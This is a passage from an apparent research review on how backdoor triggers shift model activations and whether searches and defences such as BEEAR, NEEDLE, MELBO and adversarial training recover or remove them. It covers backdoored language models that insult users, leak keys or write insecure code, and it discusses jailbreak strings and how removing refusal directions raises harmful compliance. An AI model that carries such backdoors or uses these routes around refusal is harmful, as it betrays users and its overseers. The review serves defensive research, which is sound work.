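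### How the response changes the measured shift

For the insult, each run kept its own response, so the trigger shift was the average activation while the model wrote "You are stupid!" minus the average while it wrote an ordinary answer. Those averages would differ in any model that wrote those two texts, even one without a backdoor.

Kim and colleagues recognised this problem for the refusal backdoor. The trigger makes the model refuse, so a contrast between triggered and ordinary responses would largely measure refusal. They instead generated one answer to the prompt without the trigger and ran the model over that answer twice, once after the plain prompt and once after the triggered prompt. Because the response text is identical in both runs, any difference comes from the trigger.

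The choice may matter a lot. On Gemma, the insult trigger moved activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along b. Across the edited layers, the insult signal was 100 to 10,000 times as strong as the refusal signal. Some of that gap probably comes from the response text. Measuring the insult backdoor both ways would show how much, which this comparison can't do because the two backdoors also differ in what they do.

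Neither version of the shift is ideal for comparison with a latent adversary. BEEAR adds its perturbation to the last five prompt tokens, before the model has generated anything. A shift averaged over the model's own responses also includes the effects of carrying out the behaviour, while BEEAR's perturbation only has to start it. Averaging over a shared response removes most of these effects, but makes the model process an answer it wouldn't have generated.

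Deleting the trigger shift at the end of the prompt, which would be the natural counterpart, had no effect on the insult on Gemma. Kim and colleagues found that using the first response token instead still left the insult rate at 78.5%. Even a found direction that perfectly matched the shift at the last prompt token would therefore match something this backdoor doesn't need. The reason may be that attention lets each response token read the trigger directly, wherever it is in the prompt, so the last prompt token doesn't have to carry that information.

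### Overlap with refusal

The trigger shift can also contain a large part of an ordinary behaviour, such as refusal. The size of that part varies between backdoors, based on the cosines that Kim and colleagues averaged over the edited layers. They used absolute values, so the averages don't show whether the trigger pushes towards refusal or away from it.

| Backdoor | Model | Cosine with main refusal direction | Cosine with four-dimensional refusal space |
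|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Gemma | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Insult | Qwen | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Secret key in code | Gemma | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Secret key in code | Qwen | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Gemma | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Qwen | 0.66 | 0.86 |

The three extra dimensions affect refusal. Deleting only them, and leaving the main direction in place, lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95.3% to 26.6% on Gemma and from 96.1% to 59.4% on Qwen. After random deletions of the same size, the rate was still at least 64.1% on Gemma and 74.2% on Qwen. The overlap also matters in practice. When Kim and colleagues deleted the insult direction from Gemma without protecting refusal, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose by 14 points, compared with 5.8 points under the full method, which protects refusal.

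Protecting refusal makes the edit larger. Since u has length √(1 − overlap²), the edit is 1/√(1 − overlap²) times the size of a plain deletion. That is 9% larger at an overlap of 0.40 and about twice as large at 0.86, which helps explain why the refusal backdoor on Qwen was the hardest to remove.

Kim and colleagues report this overlap as 0.86 in one section, but they give it as 0.73 when explaining why they share the response, and cite that same section. They don't account for the difference. One figure may come from separate responses and the other from a shared one, or the two may average over different layers or triggers. An overlap of 0.73 accounts for 53% of the shift's squared length, and 0.86 accounts for 74%. If 0.86 comes from the shared-response version, sharing the response left most of the refusal in the shift.

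Either figure is a reason to be cautious about high cosines. If a search on Qwen found only the model's main refusal direction, that direction would have a cosine of 0.66, ignoring sign, with the refusal backdoor's shift, even though the search had found nothing specific to the trigger. An experimenter can guard against this by removing the refusal space from both vectors and comparing what remains. This correction would make little difference for the code backdoor.

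### Adding and subtracting in vision transformers

The sufficiency test missing for NEEDLE has been done on image classifiers. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and removing the trigger shift in backdoored models from a public collection. The backdoors made the models assign any triggered image to one target class. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the model uses it to make its prediction.

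They measured the shift at the CLS token alone and at all tokens together. The all-token version is a set of vectors, one for each patch and one for CLS. They added the shift to clean images and counted how many the model assigned to the target class, then subtracted it from triggered images and counted how many got their true label back. For each model, they used the layer where the combined score for the two tests rose most sharply. They didn't tune the strength of the shift. The averages below cover the 33 models whose backdoors worked more than 90% of the time.

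| Images | Clean images sent to target class, CLS only | Same, all tokens | Triggered images given true label, CLS only | Same, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 96.5% | 22.8% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.1% | 87.5% | 19.7% | 39.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 89.0% | 99.5% | 21.6% | 51.9% |

Adding the average shift to all tokens worked nearly as well as the trigger itself, which succeeded on 97.7% of images, so the shift is sufficient for most of these backdoors. Subtracting the shift worked much less well, partly because the trigger damages the image, and a classifier may get a damaged image wrong even without a backdoor.

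Karayalçin and colleagues also edited the weights to remove the direction, a single vector taken from one layer, from every layer's output. This is a stricter use of "one direction" than NEEDLE's, which has a separate vector for each layer. The average attack success rate fell to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edit worked less well against Blended, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image. On CIFAR-100, with 5% of the training images poisoned, Blended's success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. A picture spread over every patch may need several directions, since the model has to recognise a different piece of it in each place.

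In the layer-by-layer results, adding the all-token shift worked from the earliest layers when the trigger was a fixed patch or overlay, but the early shift fell short of the real trigger when the trigger varied from image to image. At the CLS token, the shift did almost nothing in early layers for any attack, and then its effect rose sharply within two or three layers. Stealthy triggers, such as a slight warping of the whole image, reached CLS in earlier layers than visible patches did.

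The early failure makes sense if the shift for each image i is split, as with BEEAR's drift plots, into a common part and a specific part:

tᵢ = c + sᵢ

where c is the same for all images and the image-specific parts sᵢ average out to zero. Averaging over many images leaves only c, and c is all that steering adds to a clean image. A fixed patch changes the same pixels in much the same way every time, so c is large from the start. A warp might brighten a given patch in one image and darken it in another, and these changes cancel in the average. Later layers may compute something like "this image is warped", which is the same for every image, and c then becomes large.

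Karayalçin and colleagues found that the same attack gave similar curves across datasets and poisoning rates. They also fine-tuned two other kinds of vision transformer, with a patch trigger and a warp trigger. The all-token shift again worked from the first layers for the patch, but only from a few layers in for the warp.

Success in the last layers is weaker evidence. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that subtracting the shift there might just stop the model from predicting the target class. By the same reasoning, adding it might work because the vector now represents the target class. A vector averaged from clean images of that class might do the same in a model without a backdoor. The most informative layers are therefore those after the image-specific parts stop dominating and before the prediction starts to dominate.

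### The same pattern in another architecture

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (*Kill it with FIRE*, 2026) ran the subtraction test on residual networks, an older design that processes images by convolution. They averaged the shift over 100 pairs of clean and triggered images and subtracted it at one of five depths. The table gives the share of triggered images that one CIFAR-10 model then classified correctly. Without the subtraction, the model classified fewer than 6% correctly for each of the four triggers.

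| Trigger | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Clean images, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 91.8% |
| Faint overlay | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% | 93.6% |
| Warp | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% | 91.2% |
| Pattern generated for each image | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% | 91.3% |

The warp can first be removed at depth 2, while the pattern generated for each image can be removed only at the last depth. One would expect this if c started small and grew. Across 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network, accuracy after subtraction at the best depth was within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 cases and within about 5 points in 18.

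The overlay shows the opposite trend, with accuracy falling from 93.0% to 50.6% as the shift is subtracted at later layers. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that later layers discard image content. If the trigger has already caused the network to lose the information it needs to recognise a horse, subtracting the trigger shift won't restore that information. A failed subtraction at a late layer therefore doesn't mean that the shift summarises the trigger poorly there. Adding the shift to clean images would be a better test.

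FIRE also has a version for defenders who don't know the trigger, which averages two vectors. The first is the average activation of suspicious images minus the average for clean ones. The second is the average difference in activation between suspicious images and blurred or recoloured copies of them, since blurring tends to damage triggers more than ordinary content. Because this method needs a detector that has already picked out images containing the trigger, its estimate isn't a found direction in the sense that BEEAR's is.

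Ahlers and colleagues report no cosine between this estimate and the shift from paired images, so only the accuracies can be compared. On the CIFAR-10 model in the table, the estimate averaged 72.8% accuracy over all seven attacks by the tenth suspicious image, while the paired shift averaged 88.3% at its best depth. But the paired shift came from 100 pairs, and its depth was chosen with knowledge of the results. The estimate used ten images and the first depth where the prediction changed. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so it is little evidence of the angle between the two vectors.

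### A sleeper agent that steering barely changed

A small course project from October 2024 to January 2025 seems to suggest the opposite. Its author used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B as a sleeper agent that reasons in a scratchpad and then writes insecure code when the prompt contains the trigger. They then tried to steer it towards secure code with three vectors, based on contrasts in code, sentiment and the trigger word. They applied each vector at three strengths to 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without it.

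None of the vectors significantly reduced insecure code on triggered prompts, and steering seemed to increase it slightly on prompts without the trigger. The lowest steering strength had almost no effect, and the highest made the model incoherent. Occasionally a steered model wrote in its scratchpad that it should now follow security best practices because the year was 2024, but in most cases it still showed the backdoor behavior.

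The method is at least as good an explanation for this result as the backdoor. Only the trigger-word vector resembled a trigger shift, and the project includes no check that it captured what the trigger does. The author tested the other two vectors by reversing them in a model without the backdoor, which moderately increased insecure code. That shows they affect code security in general, but not that they cancel a trigger. The measurements were also noisy, because another language model judged the code and misjudged a fairly high proportion of known examples.

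NEEDLE completely removed a code backdoor triggered by a year, which makes it harder to blame this kind of backdoor in general. But that backdoor inserted one fixed string and involved no scratchpad. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the trigger can also affect the code through that text, and a weak steering vector may not block this route. To test whether this happened, one could measure the trigger shift on full coding prompts, add it to clean ones, and check whether the scratchpad and the code both change.

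### Where a single vector is a fair standard

For a fixed image trigger, the average shift in activations is a fair standard from the early layers onwards, provided it keeps a separate vector for each position. For a trigger that varies with the image, it becomes fair only at the depth where adding it to clean images reproduces the trigger's effect. In earlier layers, we could not judge a search by a low cosine similarity between the direction it found and the average shift.

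Language models are harder to judge because almost all the evidence comes from removing a vector rather than adding one. For fixed words such as "BadMagic", the shift in activations measured over the whole response, at middle and later layers, captures something the backdoor needs. A style trigger, such as Shakespearean English, probably shifts activations differently for different prompts, because it changes the words of each prompt differently. A single vector from an early layer would average over these unlike changes. One vector would be a reasonable summary only at a layer that represents the style itself.

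BEEAR's perturbation acts at layer 9 on the last five prompt tokens. NEEDLE's default edits begin at layer 12 and use vectors from the response, so they don't show whether the trigger shift matters where BEEAR acts. An experimenter should test this by adding the shift to clean prompts at layer 9 on those five tokens before computing its cosine similarity with BEEAR's perturbation. If the backdoor behaviour doesn't appear, a mismatch between the two directions wouldn't be evidence against the latent adversary.

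## Adversarial perturbations measured against the trigger direction in image classifiers

Work on image classifiers comes closer to directly comparing what a search finds with what the trigger does. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched for small changes to an image that make a backdoored model predict the attacker's class. They then checked whether those changes shift the model's activations in the same direction as the trigger. Unlike BEEAR's latent adversaries, their searches alter pixels, and only the comparison uses activations, which papers on image models usually call features.

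They argue that a backdoor responds to many pixel patterns besides its trigger, because poisoned training maps them all into one region of feature space. They use "alternative trigger" for a pattern that reaches this region without looking like the original trigger. If they are right, a defence can stop the original trigger from working and still leave the backdoor in place.

### The trigger direction just before the classifier

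Abad and colleagues fine-tuned two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the training images with one of four triggers. BadNets adds a 3-by-3-pixel white square in the corner, Blend mixes in a faint Hello Kitty picture, WaNet warps the image slightly, and Input-Aware uses a second network to generate a different pattern for each image. All four triggers cause the classifier to label the image as class 0.

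They measured the trigger shift t at the average-pooling layer, which gives 512 numbers per image, and scaled it to length 1 to get the trigger direction d. To check that d captures the backdoor, they moved the features φ(x) of 100 clean images along it:

φ_α = φ(x) + α s d, where s = ‖φ(x with trigger) − φ(x)‖

At α = 1, the features have moved as far as the trigger would have moved them. For BadNets on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the average probability of the target class was about 7% at α = 0, about 90% at α = 0.6 and nearly 100% at α = 1.

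So the direction is sufficient to produce the backdoor's prediction, but this test is easy to pass here, as it was in the last layers of the vision transformers. In ResNet-18, only one linear step separates these features, φ, from the prediction. The score of class k is w_k · φ plus a constant, so adding a vector v raises the target's lead over class k by (w_target − w_k) · v. Any v that raises the target's score more than every other class's would produce the same smooth rise in probability.

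### Three ways to search for a perturbation

All three searches use projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in small steps and, after each step, limits each pixel's total change from the original to a fixed budget. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The untargeted search only tries to make the correct class unlikely. The targeted search tries to make class 0 likely. The feature-guided search also aims for class 0, but it gets a bonus for features that point along the trigger direction:

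J(x) = −loss(class 0 for x) + β φ(x) · d

Because it needs d, the guided search can only be run by someone who already has the trigger.

The untargeted search rarely ended at class 0, which was among the least common wrong answers. For WaNet on CIFAR-10 it did so for 1.03% of images. The other two searches usually succeeded, as these ResNet-18 results show:

| Images | Trigger | Targeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 32/255 | Guided, 32/255 |
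|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 98.2% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 97.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-Aware | 22.3% | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| TinyImageNet | BadNets | 34.5% | 93.2% | 89.5% |
| TinyImageNet | Blend | 91.5% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| TinyImageNet | WaNet | 50.6% | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| TinyImageNet | Input-Aware | 10.7% | 68.8% | 63.4% |

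Abad and colleagues suggest that guidance becomes more valuable as images get larger. But at the 32/255 budget, the guided search never beat the targeted one on these two datasets or on CIFAR-100, even though their listed settings give the guided search 200 steps and the targeted search 20. Using the trigger's direction didn't help the search reach the target class. Either the targeted search was already moving in that direction, or another direction worked just as well.

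Other teams got different results from the untargeted search. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* that more than 40% of untargeted perturbations caused the model to predict the backdoor's target class, while in clean models the predictions were spread evenly over the classes. In the CIFAR-10 vision transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues tested at a 10% poisoning rate, the share was about 38% for WaNet and 20% for BadNets, compared with 11% for an even spread over the nine wrong classes. On CIFAR-100, the share was often below 1%.

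Some of the disagreement may come from differences in backdoor strength. The WaNet trigger worked 99.5% of the time in Mu's CIFAR-10 model but only 60.3% of the time in Abad's ResNet-18. Mu and colleagues also chose a different perturbation size for each trigger. Neither difference explains the disagreement over BadNets, which worked 97.3% of the time for Abad and colleagues. An untargeted search that doesn't reach the backdoor's target class isn't evidence that a model is clean.

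### Do the perturbations follow the trigger, or just the target class?

The guided search was rewarded for aligning with the trigger direction, so its alignment is not an independent finding. The targeted search is more informative because it was given the target class but not the trigger. Abad and colleagues plot its alignment in an appendix but report no numerical values. They say that the guided perturbations aligned better in every setting, and that the gap grew as they raised β to 10. They also describe the two alignments as similar, and conclude that both searches converge on the backdoor's region.

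Even a high cosine similarity would be hard to interpret without a baseline. For random vectors with 512 entries, the standard deviation of the cosine is only about 0.044. But successful targeted perturbations and the trigger both make the model predict class 0, so the shifts they cause in the activations just before the classifier should be somewhat similar for that reason alone.

Karayalçin and colleagues come closest to providing a control. They made untargeted perturbations with a budget of 8/255 and measured the cosine between the shift each one caused in the CLS token and the shift caused by the trigger. They separated perturbations that moved the image into the target class from the rest. The averages below are for CIFAR-100 at a 5% poisoning rate. BPP's trigger slightly coarsens the image's colours, and TrojanNN's is a visible patch.

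| Trigger | Layer 6, landed on target | Layer 6, landed elsewhere | Layer 11, landed on target | Layer 11, landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPP | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| WaNet | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.73 | −0.05 |
| BadNets | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| TrojanNN | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

For the two subtle triggers, the match is strong from the middle of the network onwards. This is the clearest evidence so far that a search with no knowledge of the trigger can find the trigger's direction. The match is probably strong because both triggers are faint changes spread over the whole image, which a search limited to faint changes can imitate, whereas it can't reproduce a white square.

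For the two patches, the cosine stays low until the last two layers measured, 10 and 11, and rises there only for perturbations that reached the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues mostly attribute the BadNets rise to the shared prediction. Cosines of about 0.3 in the last layers may therefore say nothing about the backdoor. (The low BadNets value at layer 6 doesn't prove much either, as patch triggers tend to reach the CLS token late.)

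In the same data, zero is a poor baseline for cosine similarity in early layers. At a 10% poisoning rate, perturbations that failed to produce the backdoor's target class still had an average cosine of 0.51 with the Blend trigger's shift at layer 1. The average was −0.59 for SSBA, a faint trigger that varies with the image. In magnitude, both averages are more than ten times the chance level for random vectors with the same number of dimensions.

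Abad and colleagues measured alignment at the layer where the target class has the most influence. A better control would subtract the average features of other clean images from those of clean class 0 images, remove the resulting direction from both the trigger shift and the perturbation's shift, and compare what is left. They don't report such a control, so their alignment plots can't show whether the perturbation matches the backdoor itself or only its target class.

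The older feature comparisons by Mu and colleagues have the same weakness. They measured the distance between the features of perturbed and triggered images just before the final layer. Images perturbed using the backdoored model were closer to the triggered images than those perturbed using a clean model, with distances of 15.85 against 48.13 for WaNet and 78.18 against 135.91 for a trigger of faint stripes. But their two-dimensional plot of the features places ordinary pictures of the target class alongside both groups, so the perturbed images may be close to the triggered ones simply because the model classifies both as the target class.

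### Perturbations that still work after a defence

Abad and colleagues then applied two published defences to CIFAR-10 models. BAN fine-tunes the model while an adversary adds noise to its neurons, so it closely resembles latent adversarial training. NAD fine-tunes the model to match the internal attention maps of a clean model. After each defence, they tested the original trigger and ran the guided search on the repaired model.

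| Trigger | Original trigger after BAN | Guided search after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Guided search after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

With ten classes, chance is 10%, so the original triggers had almost stopped working. Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor itself survived. That follows only if the same search would fail on a model that never had a backdoor, and they didn't run the search on such a model. They tested clean models only with the trigger patterns, which produced class 0 at about the chance rate. Researchers first discovered adversarial perturbations in ordinary classifiers, so a targeted search would probably work well on clean models too.

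The Input-Aware row gives a further reason for doubt. The paper's default budget for the guided search is 8/255, at which the targeted search reached class 0 on the undefended model only 22.3% of the time. If the defence results also use this default, the repaired models were much easier to attack than the backdoored one, which a leftover backdoor can't explain. If they use 32/255, there is no such discrepancy, because the guided search's success rate was already 92.4% before the defence.

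In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took a defended model and retrained a copy on a few poisoned images until its backdoor came back. They then trained a generator to perturb each image, by at most 16/255, so that the defended model would respond as the retrained copy did. The perturbations also worked on a clean model, so Min and colleagues suspected that they were acting as ordinary adversarial examples and added a penalty for perturbations that fool a model without the backdoor. Abad and colleagues have no such penalty, and a bonus for following the trigger direction d doesn't replace it, because d may largely represent the target class.

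There is better evidence that part of the backdoor survives these defences. Min and colleagues also retrained defended models for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of them poisoned, and tested the original trigger again. All the ordinary defences they tried lost much of their effect. For two of the best, the attack success rate recovered to around 82% and 85% on average. A clean model given the same retraining did not acquire the backdoor, so the defended models must have kept part of it.

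Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tried to measure what remains directly from activations. They picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger and computed a similarity score S between two models' activations on triggered images. They then put the defended model on a scale from 0 for a clean model to 1 for the backdoored one, and averaged this over the layers:

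(S(defended, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)) / (1 − S(clean, backdoored))

The score stayed high for defended models even when the trigger almost never worked. Zhu and colleagues could also revive the backdoor by adding a small perturbation to the original trigger. But the score may overstate how much of the backdoor survives. A defended model starts from the backdoored model's weights, while the clean model is trained separately, so the defended model would resemble the backdoored one more than the clean model does, even if the defence had removed the backdoor completely.

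### Training on the perturbations a search has found

Abad and colleagues end their paper with the experiment closest to BEEAR's procedure. They generated guided perturbations on a backdoored model, fine-tuned the model on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and ran the guided search again. If the perturbations work through the same activations as the trigger, this training should also disable the trigger.

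Unfortunately, they don't report that retest. Their main text describes the outcome as a failure to remove the "original trigger", but an appendix specifies that the success rate after unlearning belongs to the guided perturbations used in the training. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Trigger | Perturbations used in training, after it (8/255) | Guided search before training (32/255) | New guided search after training (32/255) |
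|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Blend | 95.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WaNet | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Input-Aware | 17.8% | 92.4% | 73.8% |

For three of the four triggers, the training had almost no effect, even against the perturbations it used. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor occupies a broad region, so blocking one route leaves others open. But the route they trained on stayed open too, so the training itself may have been ineffective. They generated the perturbations once, before training, whereas BEEAR repeats its search as the model changes. The low Input-Aware figure isn't much of a success, because the targeted search had reached only 22.3% at that budget before training.

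Mu and colleagues had done the missing retest in 2022, with untargeted perturbations. They perturbed a small set of clean images, fine-tuned the backdoored model on them with correct labels, fine-tuned it again on the unperturbed images, and then tested the real trigger. These are their results on TinyImageNet:

| Trigger | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
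| BadNets | 99.9% | 99.3% | 1.7% |
| Blend | 99.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Faint stripes | 99.7% | 42.1% | 4.1% |
| WaNet | 99.9% | 77.5% | 5.3% |

Except for Blend, which plain fine-tuning had already removed, the perturbations made a large difference. The adversary didn't know the trigger, so this is a pixel-level counterpart to BEEAR, with the control that such a test needs. (The control isn't perfect, because the version with perturbations has an extra round of training.)

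It is less clear whether a match explains the success. In the BadNets experiment, training on faint perturbations almost completely removed a backdoor triggered by a visible patch, although in the vision transformers such perturbations barely aligned with a patch's direction until the last layers. The two experiments used different architectures, so the perturbations may have matched better in Mu's networks. If they didn't, a close match isn't necessary to remove the backdoor. Training a model to ignore faint perturbations towards wrong classes might weaken the final step from features to the target class, which the backdoor also depends on.

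Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned models on images with the real trigger and correct labels. This brought the original trigger's success rate close to chance for every attack except Input-Aware, but the guided search often still worked afterwards. Min and colleagues included the same kind of training as a comparison, and found that those models resisted attempts to restore the backdoor by retraining. One of the defences that failed this test had trained on clean images and an approximate trigger recovered by a search. Training on the exact trigger therefore seems to remove more of the backdoor than training on an approximation, which is a reason to care how closely the two triggers match even when both kinds of training bring the attack success rate near zero.

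Together, the two results with the real trigger also cast doubt on guided perturbations as a test of whether a backdoor has been removed. If a model resists relearning its backdoor but a guided search still succeeds against it, the search may be exploiting a weakness that has little to do with the backdoor.

### Other words that set off a language model's backdoor

There is some evidence of alternative triggers in language models as well. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that made the models answer harmful requests. The triggers were "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". They then tried ten other strings for each, on 50 harmful requests per string. Some of the success rates were:

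| String | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (trained trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| "BadMag" | 66% | 38% |
| "BadM" | 32% | 48% |
| "Magic" | 36% | 18% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Current year: 2024" (trained trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| "Current year:" | 58% | 60% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |

They conclude that the trigger in a backdoored language model isn't unique. However, all the alternatives are pieces of the trained trigger, so the experiment shows only that part of the trigger can be enough. There was also no test with an unrelated word or with no trigger, so planting the backdoor may have weakened refusal in general, and the 32% for "gic" on Llama could partly reflect that. On Qwen, the 6% for the same string suggests that general weakening was slight, which makes the 48% for "BadM" more convincing. With 50 requests per string, differences of about 10 points could easily be noise.

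The experiment counts harmful answers but doesn't compare the activation shifts that the different strings cause. If "Current year:" shifts the activations in a different direction from the full phrase, a latent adversary could match one direction and miss the other, even though both strings would trigger the same backdoor.

The defence that Li and colleagues built on this result searches for any three-token string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, rather than for the exact trigger. It then weakens the neurons whose activations change most when that string is present. They report that this cut attack success rates by more than 95% in relative terms across six models. But similar searches also find strings that make models with no backdoor answer harmful requests, as in the jailbreak tests by Sheshadri and colleagues. The string may therefore be an ordinary jailbreak,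 and the weakened neurons may be involved in refusal in general.

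## Steering vectors trained to produce a known backdoor response

In language models, the nearest equivalent to the image experiments is a search for one vector that makes the model give the backdoor's response. Researchers then try to identify the trigger from that vector. If they succeed, the vector must share something with the activations that the trigger causes. If they learn nothing about the trigger from the vector, it may produce the response through a different mechanism.

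### MELBO, a search with no target behaviour

Most of this work builds on a method called MELBO, which Mack and Turner (2024) introduced in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. MELBO doesn't aim at any particular response. It adds a vector δ of fixed length R at an early layer and looks for the δ that most changes the activations at a later one:

maximise Σₓ ( Σₜ ‖hₜ(x, δ) − hₜ(x, 0)‖^p )^(1/q), with ‖δ‖ = R

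Here hₜ(x, δ) is the later activation at token t of prompt x after adding δ. With p = 2 and q = 1, the sum is the total squared change. A larger p makes the search concentrate on fewer tokens.

If the vector's length, R, is too small, it has no effect, and if R is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of the prompts they tried, Mack and Turner found a range in between where the model wrote fluent answers that were quite different from its normal ones. Random vectors of the same length usually only made it rephrase its normal answer. They infer that the network must use a direction in its computations if that direction has an unusually large effect for its length.

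They also tried MELBO on a small model, Qwen-1.8B, in which they had planted arithmetic backdoors. The search brought out the backdoored behaviours without using the triggers or examples of the behaviours. One reader described MELBO as the adversary step of latent adversarial training without the training step, and Mack agreed that this was roughly right. MELBO is closest to the untargeted form of that training, since the adversaries in BEEAR and in the work of Sheshadri and colleagues start from a bad response.

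Another experiment by Mack and Turner shows that a response may reveal little about the internal state that produced it. They trained 32 mutually perpendicular vectors on a single prompt asking the 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model how to make a bomb. The model normally refuses, and most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal, but four made it answer. With two of these, the model treated the question as one about a game (Dungeons & Dragons or Minecraft). With the other two, its answers seemed to concern the real world, but in longer conversations it kept slipping into fantasy with one vector and into talk of a simulation with the other. A test that only checked for refusals would not have distinguished these four vectors.

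In the discussion under the post, Turner warned that gradient descent on a prompt's embeddings can make even a randomly initialised network output a given fact, so when a search like this produces an output, that doesn't show the network had learned that fact. He hoped that MELBO would mostly avoid this problem because it doesn't optimise for any particular output. Another commenter was more doubtful, and argued that such vectors may show what a network can be made to do rather than what it does, which is a serious limitation for identifying backdoors.

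### Adding the response to the search

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) directed the search at a specific behaviour. They assumed that an auditor could guess what a model might do wrong, such as writing insecure code, but not what would trigger it. They used concepts, such as fruit, as triggers rather than fixed strings because they thought concepts better represented misbehaviour that arises without an attacker.

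Their first method, Supervised MELBO, replaces the total change in activations with the loss on the backdoor response:

L(δ) = (1/m) Σ loss(backdoor response to xᵢ, with δ added)

δ* = the δ that minimises L(δ) + λ‖δ‖

The prompts xᵢ are harmless and don't contain the trigger, and λ sets the penalty for a long vector. This method is close to BEEAR's inner search. The main differences are that it penalizes the vector's length, has no term for the good response, and uses one vector at every token of the user's message, while BEEAR uses separate vectors at the last five tokens.

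The second method builds the vector out of features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE has a long list of feature directions, which form the columns of a matrix D, and it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Qin and colleagues used Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with automatically written descriptions of what each feature responds to. Supervised SAE-MELBO searches for the amounts v of each feature:

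v* = the v that minimises L(Dv) + λ‖v‖₁, with δ = Dv

The penalty ‖v‖₁ sums the absolute values of the feature amounts and drives most of the amounts to zero. The hope was that a vector made of a few features would be easier to interpret, and closer to something the model does naturally, than an arbitrary vector with the same effect.

Their simplest method, SAE-Attribution, doesn't train a vector. It computes the gradient of the loss at the user's tokens, averages it over tokens and prompts, and takes the dot product of that average with each feature direction. The result estimates how much adding a small amount of each feature would change the loss.

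All three methods lose the protection that Turner had hoped for because they optimise for one exact output. Qin and colleagues first tried the untargeted search, with and without an SAE. It sometimes produced the backdoor response on their simplest backdoor, but the vectors didn't work consistently across prompts and the researchers couldn't interpret them.

### Three backdoors whose triggers the search revealed

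The team planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tested each on 100 prompts without the trigger and 100 with it:

| Backdoor | Trigger | Response | Rate without trigger | Rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-Refusal | Anything related to fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
| Snow-Fruit | Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 1% | 96% |
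| Astrology | Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 0% | 91% |

Only the second half of each model was fine-tuned, so that SAEs trained on earlier layers of the original model would still apply. In the unchanged first half, a prompt about fruit causes essentially the same activations as before the backdoor was added, so a direction that matches the trigger shift there is matching the model's ordinary representation of fruit. A public SAE is likely to have features for fruit, but much less likely to have one for a nonsense trigger such as "BadMagic".

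For Fruit-Refusal, the top two features from SAE-Attribution were about fruit and agricultural harvests. The researchers also found fruit features when they compared supervised MELBO's vectors with the SAE's feature directions. Supervised SAE-MELBO did best, and every vector it found related to fruit in some way, including berries and nuts.

Snow-Fruit was harder because neither concept alone triggers the response. On prompts with no snow or fruit, SAE-Attribution gave ten features that concerned snow or seemed unrelated to the trigger. On prompts about snow, fruit features appeared. This makes sense for a gradient-based method, because if the response depended on the product of the amounts of snow and fruit, adding a little fruit would have no effect until some snow was present. Supervised MELBO found a vector that was mostly about snow and skiing, with a fruit feature ranked only ninth.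 The first vector from supervised SAE-MELBO had both snow and fruit features in its top three.

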